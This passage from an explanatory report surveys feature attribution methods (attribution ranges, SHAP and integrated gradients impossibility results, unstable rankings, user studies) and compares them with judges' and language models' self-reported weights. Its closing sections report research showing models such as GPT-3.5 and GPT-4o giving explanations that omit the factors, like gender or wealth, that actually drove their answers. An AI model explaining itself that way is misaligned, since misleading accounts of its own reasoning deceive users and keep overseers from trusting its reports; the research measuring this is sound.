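Weitze (2025) argues in *Causal Attribution Bounds* that joint effects have no single right division, but some divisions are still wrong. The paper considers two causes in sequence, such as two advertisements a customer sees, and divides the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome without either cause. A causal decomposition gives each cause the whole effect it would have without the other, plus some share, from none to all, of each joint effect.

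Weitze proves that these are exactly the divisions that meet four requirements:

- **Linearity.** The credit for a sum of outcomes is the sum of the credits, as in the Shapley value's additivity axiom.
- **No credit for no effect.** A cause that changes nothing gets nothing, much like a null player.
- **No blame for no harm.** A cause gets no negative credit if it always helps and helps at least as much when the other cause is present.
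- **Symmetry of causal changes.** If a rule rewards the first cause for bringing about the second, it must treat preventing the second in a corresponding way.

The third requirement prevents a rule from dividing the corn plant's 6 feet into 12 for the genes and −6 for the environment. The requirements also exclude "last-touch" attribution, a common practice in advertising that gives all the credit to the last advertisement someone saw, even if only an earlier one had any effect. They don't include the Shapley value's symmetry axiom, so they allow more than one answer.

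In the promise example, the cost interacts with neither of the other considerations, so one can apply the result to the promise and the threat and treat the cost separately. If the promise takes a share s of the joint effect of −6, the scores are

promise = 6 − 6s, threat = −6(1 − s), cost = −4.

As s goes from 0 to 1, the promise's score falls from 6 to 0 and the threat's rises from −6 to 0, while the cost's score is −4 for every s. The promise's and threat's scores always sum to 0, so someone who gives the promise its full 6 must also give the threat −6. The three people who disagreed at the beginning about how much the promise weighed all chose numbers from 0 to 6.

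These ranges treat the promise and the threat as separate inputs, as the assistant's formula does, but in the story the threat produced the promise. If the promise would not have been made without the threat, it has no independent effect. There are then two joint effects, 6 because the threat led to a promise and −6 because it disabled that promise. The rules can share these effects differently, so each consideration's range widens to between −6 and 6. Weitze describes two versions of the Shapley value that give different results here. Holding the other cause fixed gives the promise 3 and the threat −3, while letting the promise respond to the threat gives both 0.

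The width of these ranges comes from the question having several meanings, which is why Weitze distinguishes them from the bounds that statisticians report when the data can't settle a question. Finding the range can be difficult when the subjects are people, because no standard experiment can do it without further assumptions. A model can be run on every combination of two considerations, but this doesn't narrow the range.

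### Is a range a better report?

The midpoint of each range is the Shapley value if neither consideration influences the other. The table compares the two for several cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Shapley values | Range for the first | Range for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise and threat, 6P(1 − D) − 4C | 3, −3 | 0 to 6 | −6 to 0 |
| Promise and threat, 3P − 3D − 4C | 3, −3 | 3 | −3 |
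| Exactly one of two | 0, 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Two facts the model ignores | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both needed | ½, ½ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Either is enough | ½, ½ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Shapley values don't distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth, but the ranges do.

The midpoint can also suggest a ranking that the model doesn't determine. By Shapley values, the cost counted more against going (−4) than the threat did (−3). But the threat's range runs from −6 to 0, so it's also defensible to say that the threat counted more than the cost, or that it didn't count at all. A lender choosing which reasons to put in a refusal notice could face the same problem if its model's features interact.

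Ranges also can't distinguish cases where both considerations are needed from cases where either is enough. In both, a consideration's effect ranges from none to full. When both are needed, it has its full effect only if the other is present, and when either is enough, only if the other is absent. Distinguishing these cases requires reporting the interaction terms. Readers can calculate the ranges from those terms, but they can't recover the terms from the ranges.

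The ranges also reflect only the different ways of sharing the joint effects. The refused applicant's score had no joint effects, so each range is a single point, yet income scored −10, −40 or 80 depending on the comparison. Readers could easily take a narrow range to mean that the question is settled.

The ends of the promise's range, 0 and 6, are what Tucker would call its embedded weight and its default weight, so the range doesn't mean that its true weight lies in between. When the other consideration only affects the reason, the reason's embedded weight is always at one end of its range. For example, when someone needs help and nobody else is around, the need's weight ranges from 6 to 12, and its embedded weight is 12. A person who knows which consideration is the reason can therefore replace the range with one number, which is the midpoint only if there is no interaction. But that knowledge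 usually comes from a view about morality, not from the model's outputs.

Weitze recommends using ranges to communicate results, not to make decisions. Someone deciding what to change should work out the results of each change directly, and one choice may be best even when the ranges are wide. Weitze applies ranges to a well-known experiment on how framing affects people, where the joint effects were substantial and the ranges were wide. In another application, on help for young children, the design of the experiment removed most joint effects and the ranges were narrow. So a range is sometimes hardly more complicated than a single score, and it is most informative when a single score would be most misleading.

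## Tests of attribution scores against model behaviour

Even if there is no single correct way to divide a choice among its causes, attribution scores could help people predict what a model will do when an input changes. Someone who learns that her income counted in her favour will probably infer that a little more income would help. She may also infer that a factor with a score of 0 makes no difference. Researchers have tested inferences like these with proofs and experiments.

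### Predicting the effect of a small change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that people who use attribution scores to predict a model's behaviour may do no better than guessing. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate quantity for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its quantity were the whole model.

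Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and an applicant earns 40, in thousands of dollars. If the baseline is an income of 0, completeness requires income's score to be the output at 40 minus the output at 0. Here are four models the lender might have:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 35 | Output at 40 | Output at 45 | Income's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 30 |
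| B | 20 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| D | 80 | 45 | 50 | 55 | −30 |

Earning slightly more would help the applicant under model A, hurt her under B and change nothing under C, but income scores 30 in all three. If A and D are both linear between 35 and 45, they treat everyone in that range identically, yet their scores have opposite signs. This happens because the score compares the applicant with a distant baseline, while she wants to know about incomes close to her own. Interactions, which caused the problem with the promise and the threat, are absent from all of these models.

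The proof generalises this example. For any behaviour near the applicant's income and any number, one can keep that behaviour and change the model elsewhere, where some of the baseline cases lie, until the score equals that number. So for any two behaviours near that income, there are two models, one with each behaviour, that have the same score.

If a rule for interpreting scores answers "earning more would help" with probability q when given a score of 30, it is right about model A with probability q and about model B with probability 1 − q. A rule's guaranteed accuracy on a group of models is its accuracy on the model in that group it handles worst. Its guaranteed accuracy on models where more income helps, plus its guaranteed accuracy on models where more income hurts, therefore can't exceed 1. Tossing a coin already achieves ½ + ½, and always answering "help" achieves 1 + 0.

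The theorem assumes that the feature can take any value in an interval around its actual value, and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the lender's model could be any of a rich class, which includes models that behave as specified near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models don't. In the refused applicant's linear model, income scored −10 because it was $5,000 below average, so each extra thousand dollars must add 2 points.

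A yes-or-no consideration such as a promise has no neighbourhood, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but similar failures still occur. The promise scored 3 in both versions of the assistant, but removing it lowers the additive version's score by 3 and leaves the original's unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival comparison. That may be true, but a criterion could also score near zero because its effects in different combinations cancel out.

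### Does the problem arise in practice?

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the models people train may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues first consider a family of very simple models, ax^n − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution and n is fixed. For a suitable baseline and an input of x = 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs in between 25% and 50% of the models.

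They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. For 20 test cases from each dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising it increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Then they tried to predict both results from attribution scores.

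SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other methods that examine only the neighbourhood of the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. For integrated gradients, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally worked better than one with every feature at its average. Both were often close to guessing, though, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which to use.

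These results count against using the scores for advice, but they matter less when the scores are used to measure weight. For example, the applicant who had twice the savings her lender thought sufficient got a score of 1 for her savings, which is a reasonable weight even though saving more wouldn't help her.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that answer that question. For the applicant who earns 40, running the model with incomes of 35 and 45 shows which way the output moves.

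They also work out how many runs it takes to find out whether a model responds to a feature at all. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and one wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. With n randomly chosen test values, the probability of detecting it is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and the test never reports a change that isn't there. If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the change, so five runs detect it 92% of the time. The cost grows quickly when several features may have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the chance per run falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that 90% detection takes roughly 20,000 runs.

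Most questions about a particular reason take little compute to answer. For example, finding out what the assistant would advise without the threat takes one run. Deciding what "without the threat" means is often harder, as it was for ablation.

### Relevant features with low scores

A weaker requirement is only that the scores separate the features that mattered to a prediction from those that didn't. Logic gives a strict definition of which features matter. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if the prediction never changes when those features are fixed at their actual values and the others vary freely. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that would stop being sufficient if it lost any member.

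In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva searched small Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and found cases in which an irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they proved that such functions exist for any number of features beyond two or three.

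One of their functions is equivalent to a hiring rule. An employer hires an applicant if both of her referees, A and B, recommend her. If she passes a test, one recommendation is enough, but it has to come from B if the job is in London and from A if it is elsewhere. Suppose an applicant for a job in London passes the test, but neither referee recommends her. The employer rejects her.

Two minimal sets of facts each guarantee the rejection. In one, neither A nor B recommends her. In the other, B doesn't recommend her and the job is in London. The test is in neither set, so it is irrelevant. The Shapley values below use 1 for hiring and 0 for rejection, and average over all values of the missing facts.

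| Fact | Relevant? | Shapley value | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doesn't recommend her | Yes | −1/8 | 1/6 |
| B doesn't recommend her | Yes | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| She passes the test | No | 1/12 | 0 |
| The job is in London | Yes | 0 | 1/6 |

Huang and Marques-Silva regard such scores as misleading because they give some credit to the irrelevant test and none to the relevant location. But the test's score seems right as a measure of weight. Passing can only help an applicant, so it can't be part of what guarantees a rejection. On this definition, a consideration that only favours the other outcome is always irrelevant. The neighbour's sleep would be irrelevant to the decision to hoover, even if the person gave it some weight.

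The location's score of 0 is harder to defend. If we know only that A didn't recommend her, learning that the job is in London raises the chance that she is hired by 1/8, and if we know only that B didn't, learning this lowers the chance by 1/8. These effects cancel, as do all the others, so the location gets the same score as a fact the employer ignores.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, which Huang and Marques-Silva wrote with Olivier Létoffé, describes an even simpler case. If the first of two features is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second feature is. If the first feature is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. When both are 1, the first feature guarantees the output, yet its Shapley value is 0 and the second's is 0.25. The first feature acts like a disabler, since it stops the second from making any difference, but the disabled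 feature gets the positive score, as the coerced promise did when it scored 3. The paper also describes models with smooth, continuous outputs that have the same problem.

### Corrected scores

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva blame SHAP's value function, which averages the model's outputs when features are missing. They propose a value of 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't, and then apply Shapley's formula. Irrelevant features then always score 0 and relevant ones more than 0. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) presents scores with the same property, which it calculates by finding the smallest sets of features that could change the prediction and giving equal credit to the members of each set.

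In the hiring example, the corrected scores are 2/3 for B's refusal and 1/6 each for A's refusal and the location. The beetle's temperature and two mutations received the same scores, because in both cases the outcome requires one factor and at least one of two others.

The corrected scores are never negative, so they can't show that a fact counted against the outcome. They can also miss reasons for the outcome. The assistant advises going only if 6P(1 − D) − 4C is positive. With a threat it never is, so the threat alone guarantees the advice "don't go". The corrected scores are therefore 1 for the threat and 0 for the promise and the cost, although the cost is the only reason against going. The scores measure how much each fact helps to guarantee the verdict, which differs from how much it weighed as a reason.

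The choice between the two kinds of score often changes which features rank highest. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under each, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 for decision trees trained on measurements of iris flowers and 0 for a neural network trained on handwritten digits. It was below 0.5 for eight of the eleven datasets. They conclude that the scores have essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the decision trees but fair for most of the rest.

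### Correlated features and retraining

Rankings can also change when the lender retrains a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are typically strongly correlated. A model can predict about equally well by relying mainly on either. They note that if a lender retrains it 20 times, changing only the random numbers used in training, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and debt-to-income ratio first in the rest.

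They prove that a ranking of such features can't have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful.** If one feature has a higher score than another in a model, it ranks higher for that model.
- **Stable.** The ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete.** The ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.)

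Suppose training can produce one model in which income scores higher than the debt ratio and another in which it scores lower. Then no ranking of the two can be complete, stable and faithful. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income is also first for the second model, where the debt ratio scores higher, so the ranking isn't faithful.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics, along with about 300 supporting results. The main theorem assumes only that training can produce models with opposite rankings. Their estimates of how unequal the scores become are much rougher and need further assumptions about how training works. For a common kind of tree ensemble and two features with a correlation of 0.9, the simplest formula predicts that the favoured feature gets 5.3 times the credit of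 the other. In simulations that counted how often the trees used each feature, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

Unstable rankings appear to be common. Caraker and colleagues found them in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging their scores and reporting interchangeable features as tied. They say this reduces reversals to less than 1%.

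This advice is sensible for someone who wants to know which features matter for predicting default, since a ranking from one model may reflect chance. It is less suitable for explaining a refusal, because the lender has to report what it actually considered, and it used one model. If that model relied mostly on income, an average over 24 other models could produce a tie that describes none of them. Caraker and colleagues themselves say that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values, so instability is not evidence that the scores misdescribe the model in use. An applicant might still reasonably object that the reason for her refusal depended on a random number.

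### What people infer from the scores

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested whether people recognise the limits of attribution scores without help. They used a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit, and first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. All nine could tell from SHAP scores which features had mattered most and in which direction. But four also thought a feature's score showed what would happen if the feature changed. One noticed that three features had contributed negatively and concluded that their values were too low and should go up.

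In a larger online study, 54 people saw only SHAP scores and a short note explaining them, then answered ten questions about two new applicants. They could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation". They correctly answered 67.6% of the questions whose answers were in the scores. On the other questions, such as those about the effect of raising a feature, they chose "cannot tell" only 28.7% of the time.

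Other groups practised with a chatbot before answering the same questions without it. People whose chatbot had pointed out when a question could not be answered from the scores recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions. Those whose chatbot had also shown them an explanation containing the answer recognised 65.7%. The warnings helped, but even after the most effective training, people missed about a third of the unanswerable questions.

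Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, studied whether people can predict a model's decisions from highlighted inputs. They simulated an AI that sorted wiggly curves into two classes by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. The 200 participants saw an attribution-style heatmap marking that stretch, but for some groups the heatmap was shifted so that it only partly covered it. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions on 20 new curves.

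| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy fell clearly once the overlap was 70% or less, while the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, some participants did very well and many stayed near chance. The task was artificial, and people with more time or expertise might do better. But it also favoured the heatmaps, because in the 100% group they marked exactly the part of the input that determined the decision.

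*The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts require from explanations under the European Union's data protection law. One participant thought SHAP explanations made the model understandable, while two others thought they could be misleading. The study also reports the view that customers who don't understand the scores could still use them to contest a decision, because they would know where to inquire further.

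### What the scores can still predict

Together, the theorems and counterexamples show that attribution scores can't in general be assumed to measure influence. Without further information about the model, a positive score doesn't show that more of a feature would help, and a score of 0 doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. A higher score doesn't show that a feature did more to guarantee the result, or that it would still rank higher after retraining.

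Scores are still informative when the comparison behind them matches the prediction someone wants to make. An ablation score is exactly how much the output changes when one removes that consideration and keeps the rest. A gradient reliably shows the effect of a small enough change. If a model is additive and its features are independent, a Shapley value is exactly the feature's own contribution relative to the average, although it doesn't show how that contribution changes with the feature. Scores can also be useful without any guarantee. In the deletion tests on Llama, integrated gradients found words that mattered to the model's prediction far better than a random ranking did, so they are a reasonable way to decide which of a thousand words to test first by changing the text and rerunning the model.

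## Attribution scores and language models' own reports

One can ask whoever made a choice how much a consideration weighed in it, instead of calculating the weight. Language models readily answer such questions, and researchers have compared their answers with attribution scores and similar measures. Psychologists have made the same comparison with people since at least 1960 and have run into many of the same difficulties.

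### Judges and the weights they claim

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, studied how judges combine information. Two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues (pieces of information) about each, and two others rated the sociability of 150 people from eight personality scores. For each judge, Hoffman used regression to find the weighted sum of the cues that best predicted the ratings. The judges also divided 100 points among the cues by how important they thought each was.

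The formula's predictions correlated .95 with one intelligence judge's ratings and .83 with the other's. The judges rated the same people twice, several days apart, so Hoffman could estimate how much of the remaining error came from their own inconsistency. For the first judge, inconsistency accounted for all of it. But although the formula predicted the first judge's ratings better, the points that judge gave the cues differed from the fitted weights, most of all for three of the nine cues, while the second judge's points agreed closely with them.

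Hoffman also discusses a psychologist, D, who described a complicated way of judging sociability, in which some scores mattered only in pairs and extreme scores counted for more than middling ones. A formula with interactions, built from this description, correlated .88 with D's ratings, while a plain additive formula correlated .91. D also gave the paired scores more points than the fitted formula did. Hoffman remarked that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but he warned against generalising from one person.

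Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review of this kind of research pointed out serious discrepancies between claimed and fitted weights. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, considered that conclusion "no longer justifiable", if it ever had been. In one study they review, people rated applicants for financial aid. Fitted weights explained 80% of the variation in the ratings, the weights people claimed explained 74% on average, and equal weights explained 62%. The claimed weights were therefore informative, though less so than the fitted ones.

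Experience doesn't necessarily make people better at reporting how they weigh information. In a study of stock investments, the average claimed and fitted weights had a correlation of .79 for students but only .34 for stockbrokers. Slovic suggested that the students had recently learned how to evaluate stocks and were more aware of what they were doing, while the brokers judged more or less automatically.

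John and Edwards also criticise correlation as a way of comparing two sets of weights. If someone claimed weights of 60, 50 and 40 when the real ones were 90, 50 and 10, the correlation between the two sets would be 1. The person would have put the cues in the right order but greatly understated how much more the first mattered than the third.

### Why a good fit doesn't show that a judge adds

Hoffman didn't think a formula for D's ratings could establish that D was really adding up the scores. For positive numbers, X + Y equals √(X² + 2XY + Y²), so a judge's ratings can't show which of the two the judge calculated. He called such formulas "paramorphic", a word from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, and a formula for a judge's ratings similarly leaves part of the judge's process undescribed.

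Formulas that give different outputs can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose a judge multiplies two independent ratings, each equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The best additive formula correlates at .95 with the products, higher than the .91 for D, even though the judge doesn't add the ratings.

Such a fit can miss rare cases, as in the promise example. Suppose half of users have made a promise, half face a cost and 2% have received a threat, all independently. The formula 6P − 4C, which ignores threats, accounts for about 97% of the variation in the assistant's scores, but it is wrong by 6 whenever someone extracted the promise with threats.

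The weights in a well-fitting formula are also uncertain. John and Edwards cite Dawes and Corrigan (1974), among others, for the finding that almost any sensible weights predict about equally well when the cues are independent or positively correlated. For example, if two cues have a correlation of .8, a judge who uses only the first will have a correlation of .95 with a formula that weighs both equally. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reports that students' test scores, grades and a measure of college selectivity, weighted equally, had a correlation of .48 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, compared with .19 for the admissions committee's judgement.

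Weights matter more when no option is better than another on every attribute. Options that are good on one attribute then tend to be bad on others, so the attributes are negatively correlated and different weights lead to different choices. John and Edwards think these are the cases that matter, since nobody needs to weigh attributes to reject an option that is worse in every respect.

Fitted weights can be wrong even when a judge does combine cues by adding them. Hoffman didn't use the regression coefficients directly, because a cue that the judge never saw could get a large coefficient if it was correlated with the others. He multiplied each coefficient by the cue's own correlation with the ratings and rescaled the results to sum to 1. Suppose a judge rates pupils' ability as 1.4 times their exam marks minus their hours of tutoring, with both on a standard scale and a correlation of .71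 between them. Tutoring then has almost no correlation with the ratings, so Hoffman's method gives it a weight of about 0 and exam marks a weight of about 1. Yet the judge would be right to report marking pupils down for tutoring.

Other evidence suggests that people often don't add up cues. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) found that nonlinear formulas fitted Paul Meehl's widely used data on clinicians' judgements of mental disorder better than an additive one did. Birnbaum (1976) reports that a cue had less effect on people's predictions when more cues were available or when the other cue was more reliable. This fits a weighted average better than a sum. If a cue has a weight of 1, raising it by 10 points raises the average by 10 when it is the only cue, by 5 when there is another cue of weight 1, and by 2.5 when the other has a weight of 3.

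### Dividing up a text

Hoffman's judges received a fixed list of cues. Because a language model receives a text instead, whoever calculates attribution scores must first choose the units to score, which can be tokens, sentences, stated facts or concepts. SPEX, for example, scored words in film reviews and whole sentences in longer texts.

Tokens are the easiest units to remove, but they correspond least closely to considerations. A word such as "not" can change a model's answer without being a reason for anything, and the effect of a threat is spread across the words that describe it. Adding up those words' scores doesn't necessarily give the threat's score. When the assistant's record mentioned the threat in two fields, the fields' scores added up to −2, but the threat scored −3 as a single feature.

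Facts stated in a prompt are closer to considerations. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to answer a Bank of England survey as various British people. Each prompt described the person and gave recent inflation rates for food, restaurants, energy and other goods. They scored each rate, combining food and restaurants into one. They replaced rates with their long-run averages rather than deleting them, so energy inflation went from 88% to 4.2%. The scores therefore show how much the unusual price rises mattered compared with normal ones.

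Including the rates raised the average perceived inflation from 3.2% to 10.8%. GPT-3.5 was also especially sensitive to food prices, as people are. The approach suits prompts made up of separate facts with obvious normal values, but most arguments and stories have no such values.

### Sampling noise

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The Shapley formula uses the output for each combination of considerations several times and requires it to be the same each time. Suppose the considerations are a promise and a cost. The formula uses the promise-only output twice, once when adding the promise to an empty case and once when adding the cost to the promise. If separate runs give 5 the first time and 7 the second, the scores will sum to 1 less than they should. A consideration with no influence will also usually get a nonzero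 score, because outputs with and without it differ by chance.

*llmSHAP* compares ways of handling this. One is caching, which stores the first output for each combination and reuses it. The table gives the number of model runs for ten considerations.

| Method | Runs | Complete? | Equal scores for interchangeable considerations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with a new run each time | 10,240 | No | Yes |
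| Shapley values with caching | 1,024 | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window of three | Up to 64 | No | No |
| Ablation | 11 | No | Yes |

The "yes" entries in the last column depend on the two considerations having identical outputs in the runs themselves, which chance differences make unlikely.

Caching restores the Shapley axioms, but the scores are based on a single set of random outputs, so users may think the model is less random than it is. Averaging several runs of each combination reduces the noise, but doesn't make the scores complete if the method computes a new average each time it needs the same combination. Storing the average of several runs combines the two approaches, but takes many more runs.

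The sliding window tries every combination of a few neighbouring considerations while keeping the rest of the text, then moves along by one. With a window of one consideration, the method is the same as ablation, and with a window as long as the text, it gives Shapley values. A short window takes many fewer runs than full Shapley values but misses interactions between distant parts of a text. If the promise and the threat are too far apart to fit in the same window, the method scores the promise 0 and the threat −6, just as ablation does.

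*llmSHAP* tested these methods on lists of symptoms for which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini had to suggest a diagnosis. Scores with caching were closest to the Shapley values calculated with new runs, followed by sliding-window scores and then ablation scores, which fluctuated. Those Shapley values were themselves noisy, so even a perfect method would not have matched them exactly. The methods scored symptoms by their effect on the similarity in meaning between the answer to a partial list and the answer to the full one, so a symptom could gain credit for changing how the model phrased a diagnosis. *llmSHAP* presents the choice of method as a trade-off between speed, stability and satisfying the axioms.

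### Models trained to have known weights

A model's account of its own weights is hard to grade unless the weights are known. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore trained known weights into two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and described every option by five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each decision-maker, they drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The better option was the one with the higher weighted sum. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing the models the weights.

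To find out what the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues had them make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and estimated the weights by regression. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. Then they showed the models more pairs of options and asked them to rate, from −100 to 100, how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without stating a choice. They averaged the answers to ten such questions for each decision-maker. The models never chose and reported in the same conversation, so they couldn't work out the weights by looking back at their choices.

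In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models to report the intended weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. A third experiment used 100 new decision-makers on whom the models had not been specially trained, so the weights were ones the models already tended to use. The table shows the correlations between the reported weights and the weights estimated from the models' choices.

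| Weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in weights, before training in self-report | .54 | .50 |
| Trained-in weights, after training in self-report | .74 | .75 |
| Weights the models already had, before | .46 | .40 |
| Weights the models already had, after | .71 | .70 |

The original models, which had not learned the random weights, gave answers that correlated with those weights at only .10 and −.01, so common sense about what condo buyers like can't explain the first row. For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in similar studies of people is about .80.

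These results are good evidence that models can report something about how they choose. But a correlation of .54 means that the reports account for only 29% of the variation in the estimated weights, and .74 means 55%. Some of the remaining variation may be estimation error, since five weights were estimated from just 50 choices. The experiments also don't show that the models used introspection to produce their reports. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the models could have learned to state the weights as a side effect of learning to choose by them.

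The test also assumes additivity, since the regression had one term for each attribute and none for interactions. This is reasonable for the first two experiments, where the trained-in weights were additive by design. In the third, nobody knows how the models combined the attributes. A condo's view might affect a model's choice only if the condo is quiet. The regression would then give the view a single average weight, and the model couldn't mention the condition because it had to answer with five numbers. The two weights might agree well even though neither describes how the model chose.

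These are also the model's general weights, not its weights in a particular choice. A model could report them perfectly and still name the wrong attribute as its reason for preferring one condo to another, such as ceiling height when both condos have ceilings of the same height.

### What explanations leave out

People more often ask a model to explain an answer in words. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) begin *Walk the Talk* with an example in which they asked GPT-3.5 whether a man of 54 or a woman of 26 was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

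To measure this, they use another model, GPT-4o, to list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The tested model answers each version 50 times, and a concept's effect is how far the distribution of answers shifts. The score is the correlation, across concepts, between this effect and how often the model's explanations treat the concept as influential. Statistical models that pool information across questions make the estimates less noisy.

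On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored .75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet .62 and GPT-4o .56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored .50, .30 and .34, respectively. The 90% intervals are about 0.6 wide, so the order of the models is uncertain, but the newer models show no clear advantage over GPT-3.5. The averages also combine different kinds of failure. GPT-3.5's explanations hid the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, and this may be a worse failure than those in the other models' explanations.

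In one question, a rich man and a low-income man have volunteered for a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to say which man is generally incompetent or answer that this is undetermined. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined".

| Concept | Effect on GPT-4o's answers | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
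| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |

GPT-4o's explanations cited the ambiguity of the men's actions, but when the question didn't mention wealth, the model frequently chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model avoid judgements when social identity is involved.

In this report's terms, wealth seems to act as a disabler or an exclusionary reason, stopping the model from basing a verdict on the men's behaviour. People often leave disablers out when they list their reasons, so leaving out wealth might be excusable on its own. But the model's explanation is still misleading, because it presents the behaviour as too ambiguous to judge, and the model judges the same behaviour when it doesn't know who is rich.

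The effect measure has no direction, so it can't show whether a concept counted for or against an answer. It also changes one concept at a time, as ablation does, so it misses considerations that back each other up. In a medical question about a young woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, Claude's explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. She also calls herself fat and refuses food, so the model might have used all these clues and still reached the same diagnosis without any one of them. The explanations' failure to ever mention her mental state on arrival is harder to excuse, because that concept had the largest effect of all, 0.32.

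### SHAP and self-explanations in finance

Two studies compared self-explanations directly with SHAP values. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open models predict from records whether companies would go bankrupt, loans would be repaid and finance workers' licences would expire. For each numerical feature, they calculated SHAP values for 250 cases and classified the feature's influence as positive, negative or neutral, depending on whether the SHAP values rose or fell with the feature. They separately asked the models to classify each feature's impact, with or without a brief explanation.

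| Model | Agreement with SHAP | Agreement when the model also explained its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |

With three possible answers, random guessing would agree 33% of the time. The study concludes that these models can't identify a feature's impact on their predictions.

This may be true, but the question was a poor way to find out. It was worded, "What impact do you think this feature will have on the classification task?" A model could reasonably answer "positive" because a feature is useful for predicting bankruptcy, even if higher values make bankruptcy less likely. The prompt also included only the feature's name, not a case the model had just judged, so the answer may describe companies rather than the model's own judgments. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that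 the models respond to associations with words such as "profit", and suggest replacing the names with neutral labels.

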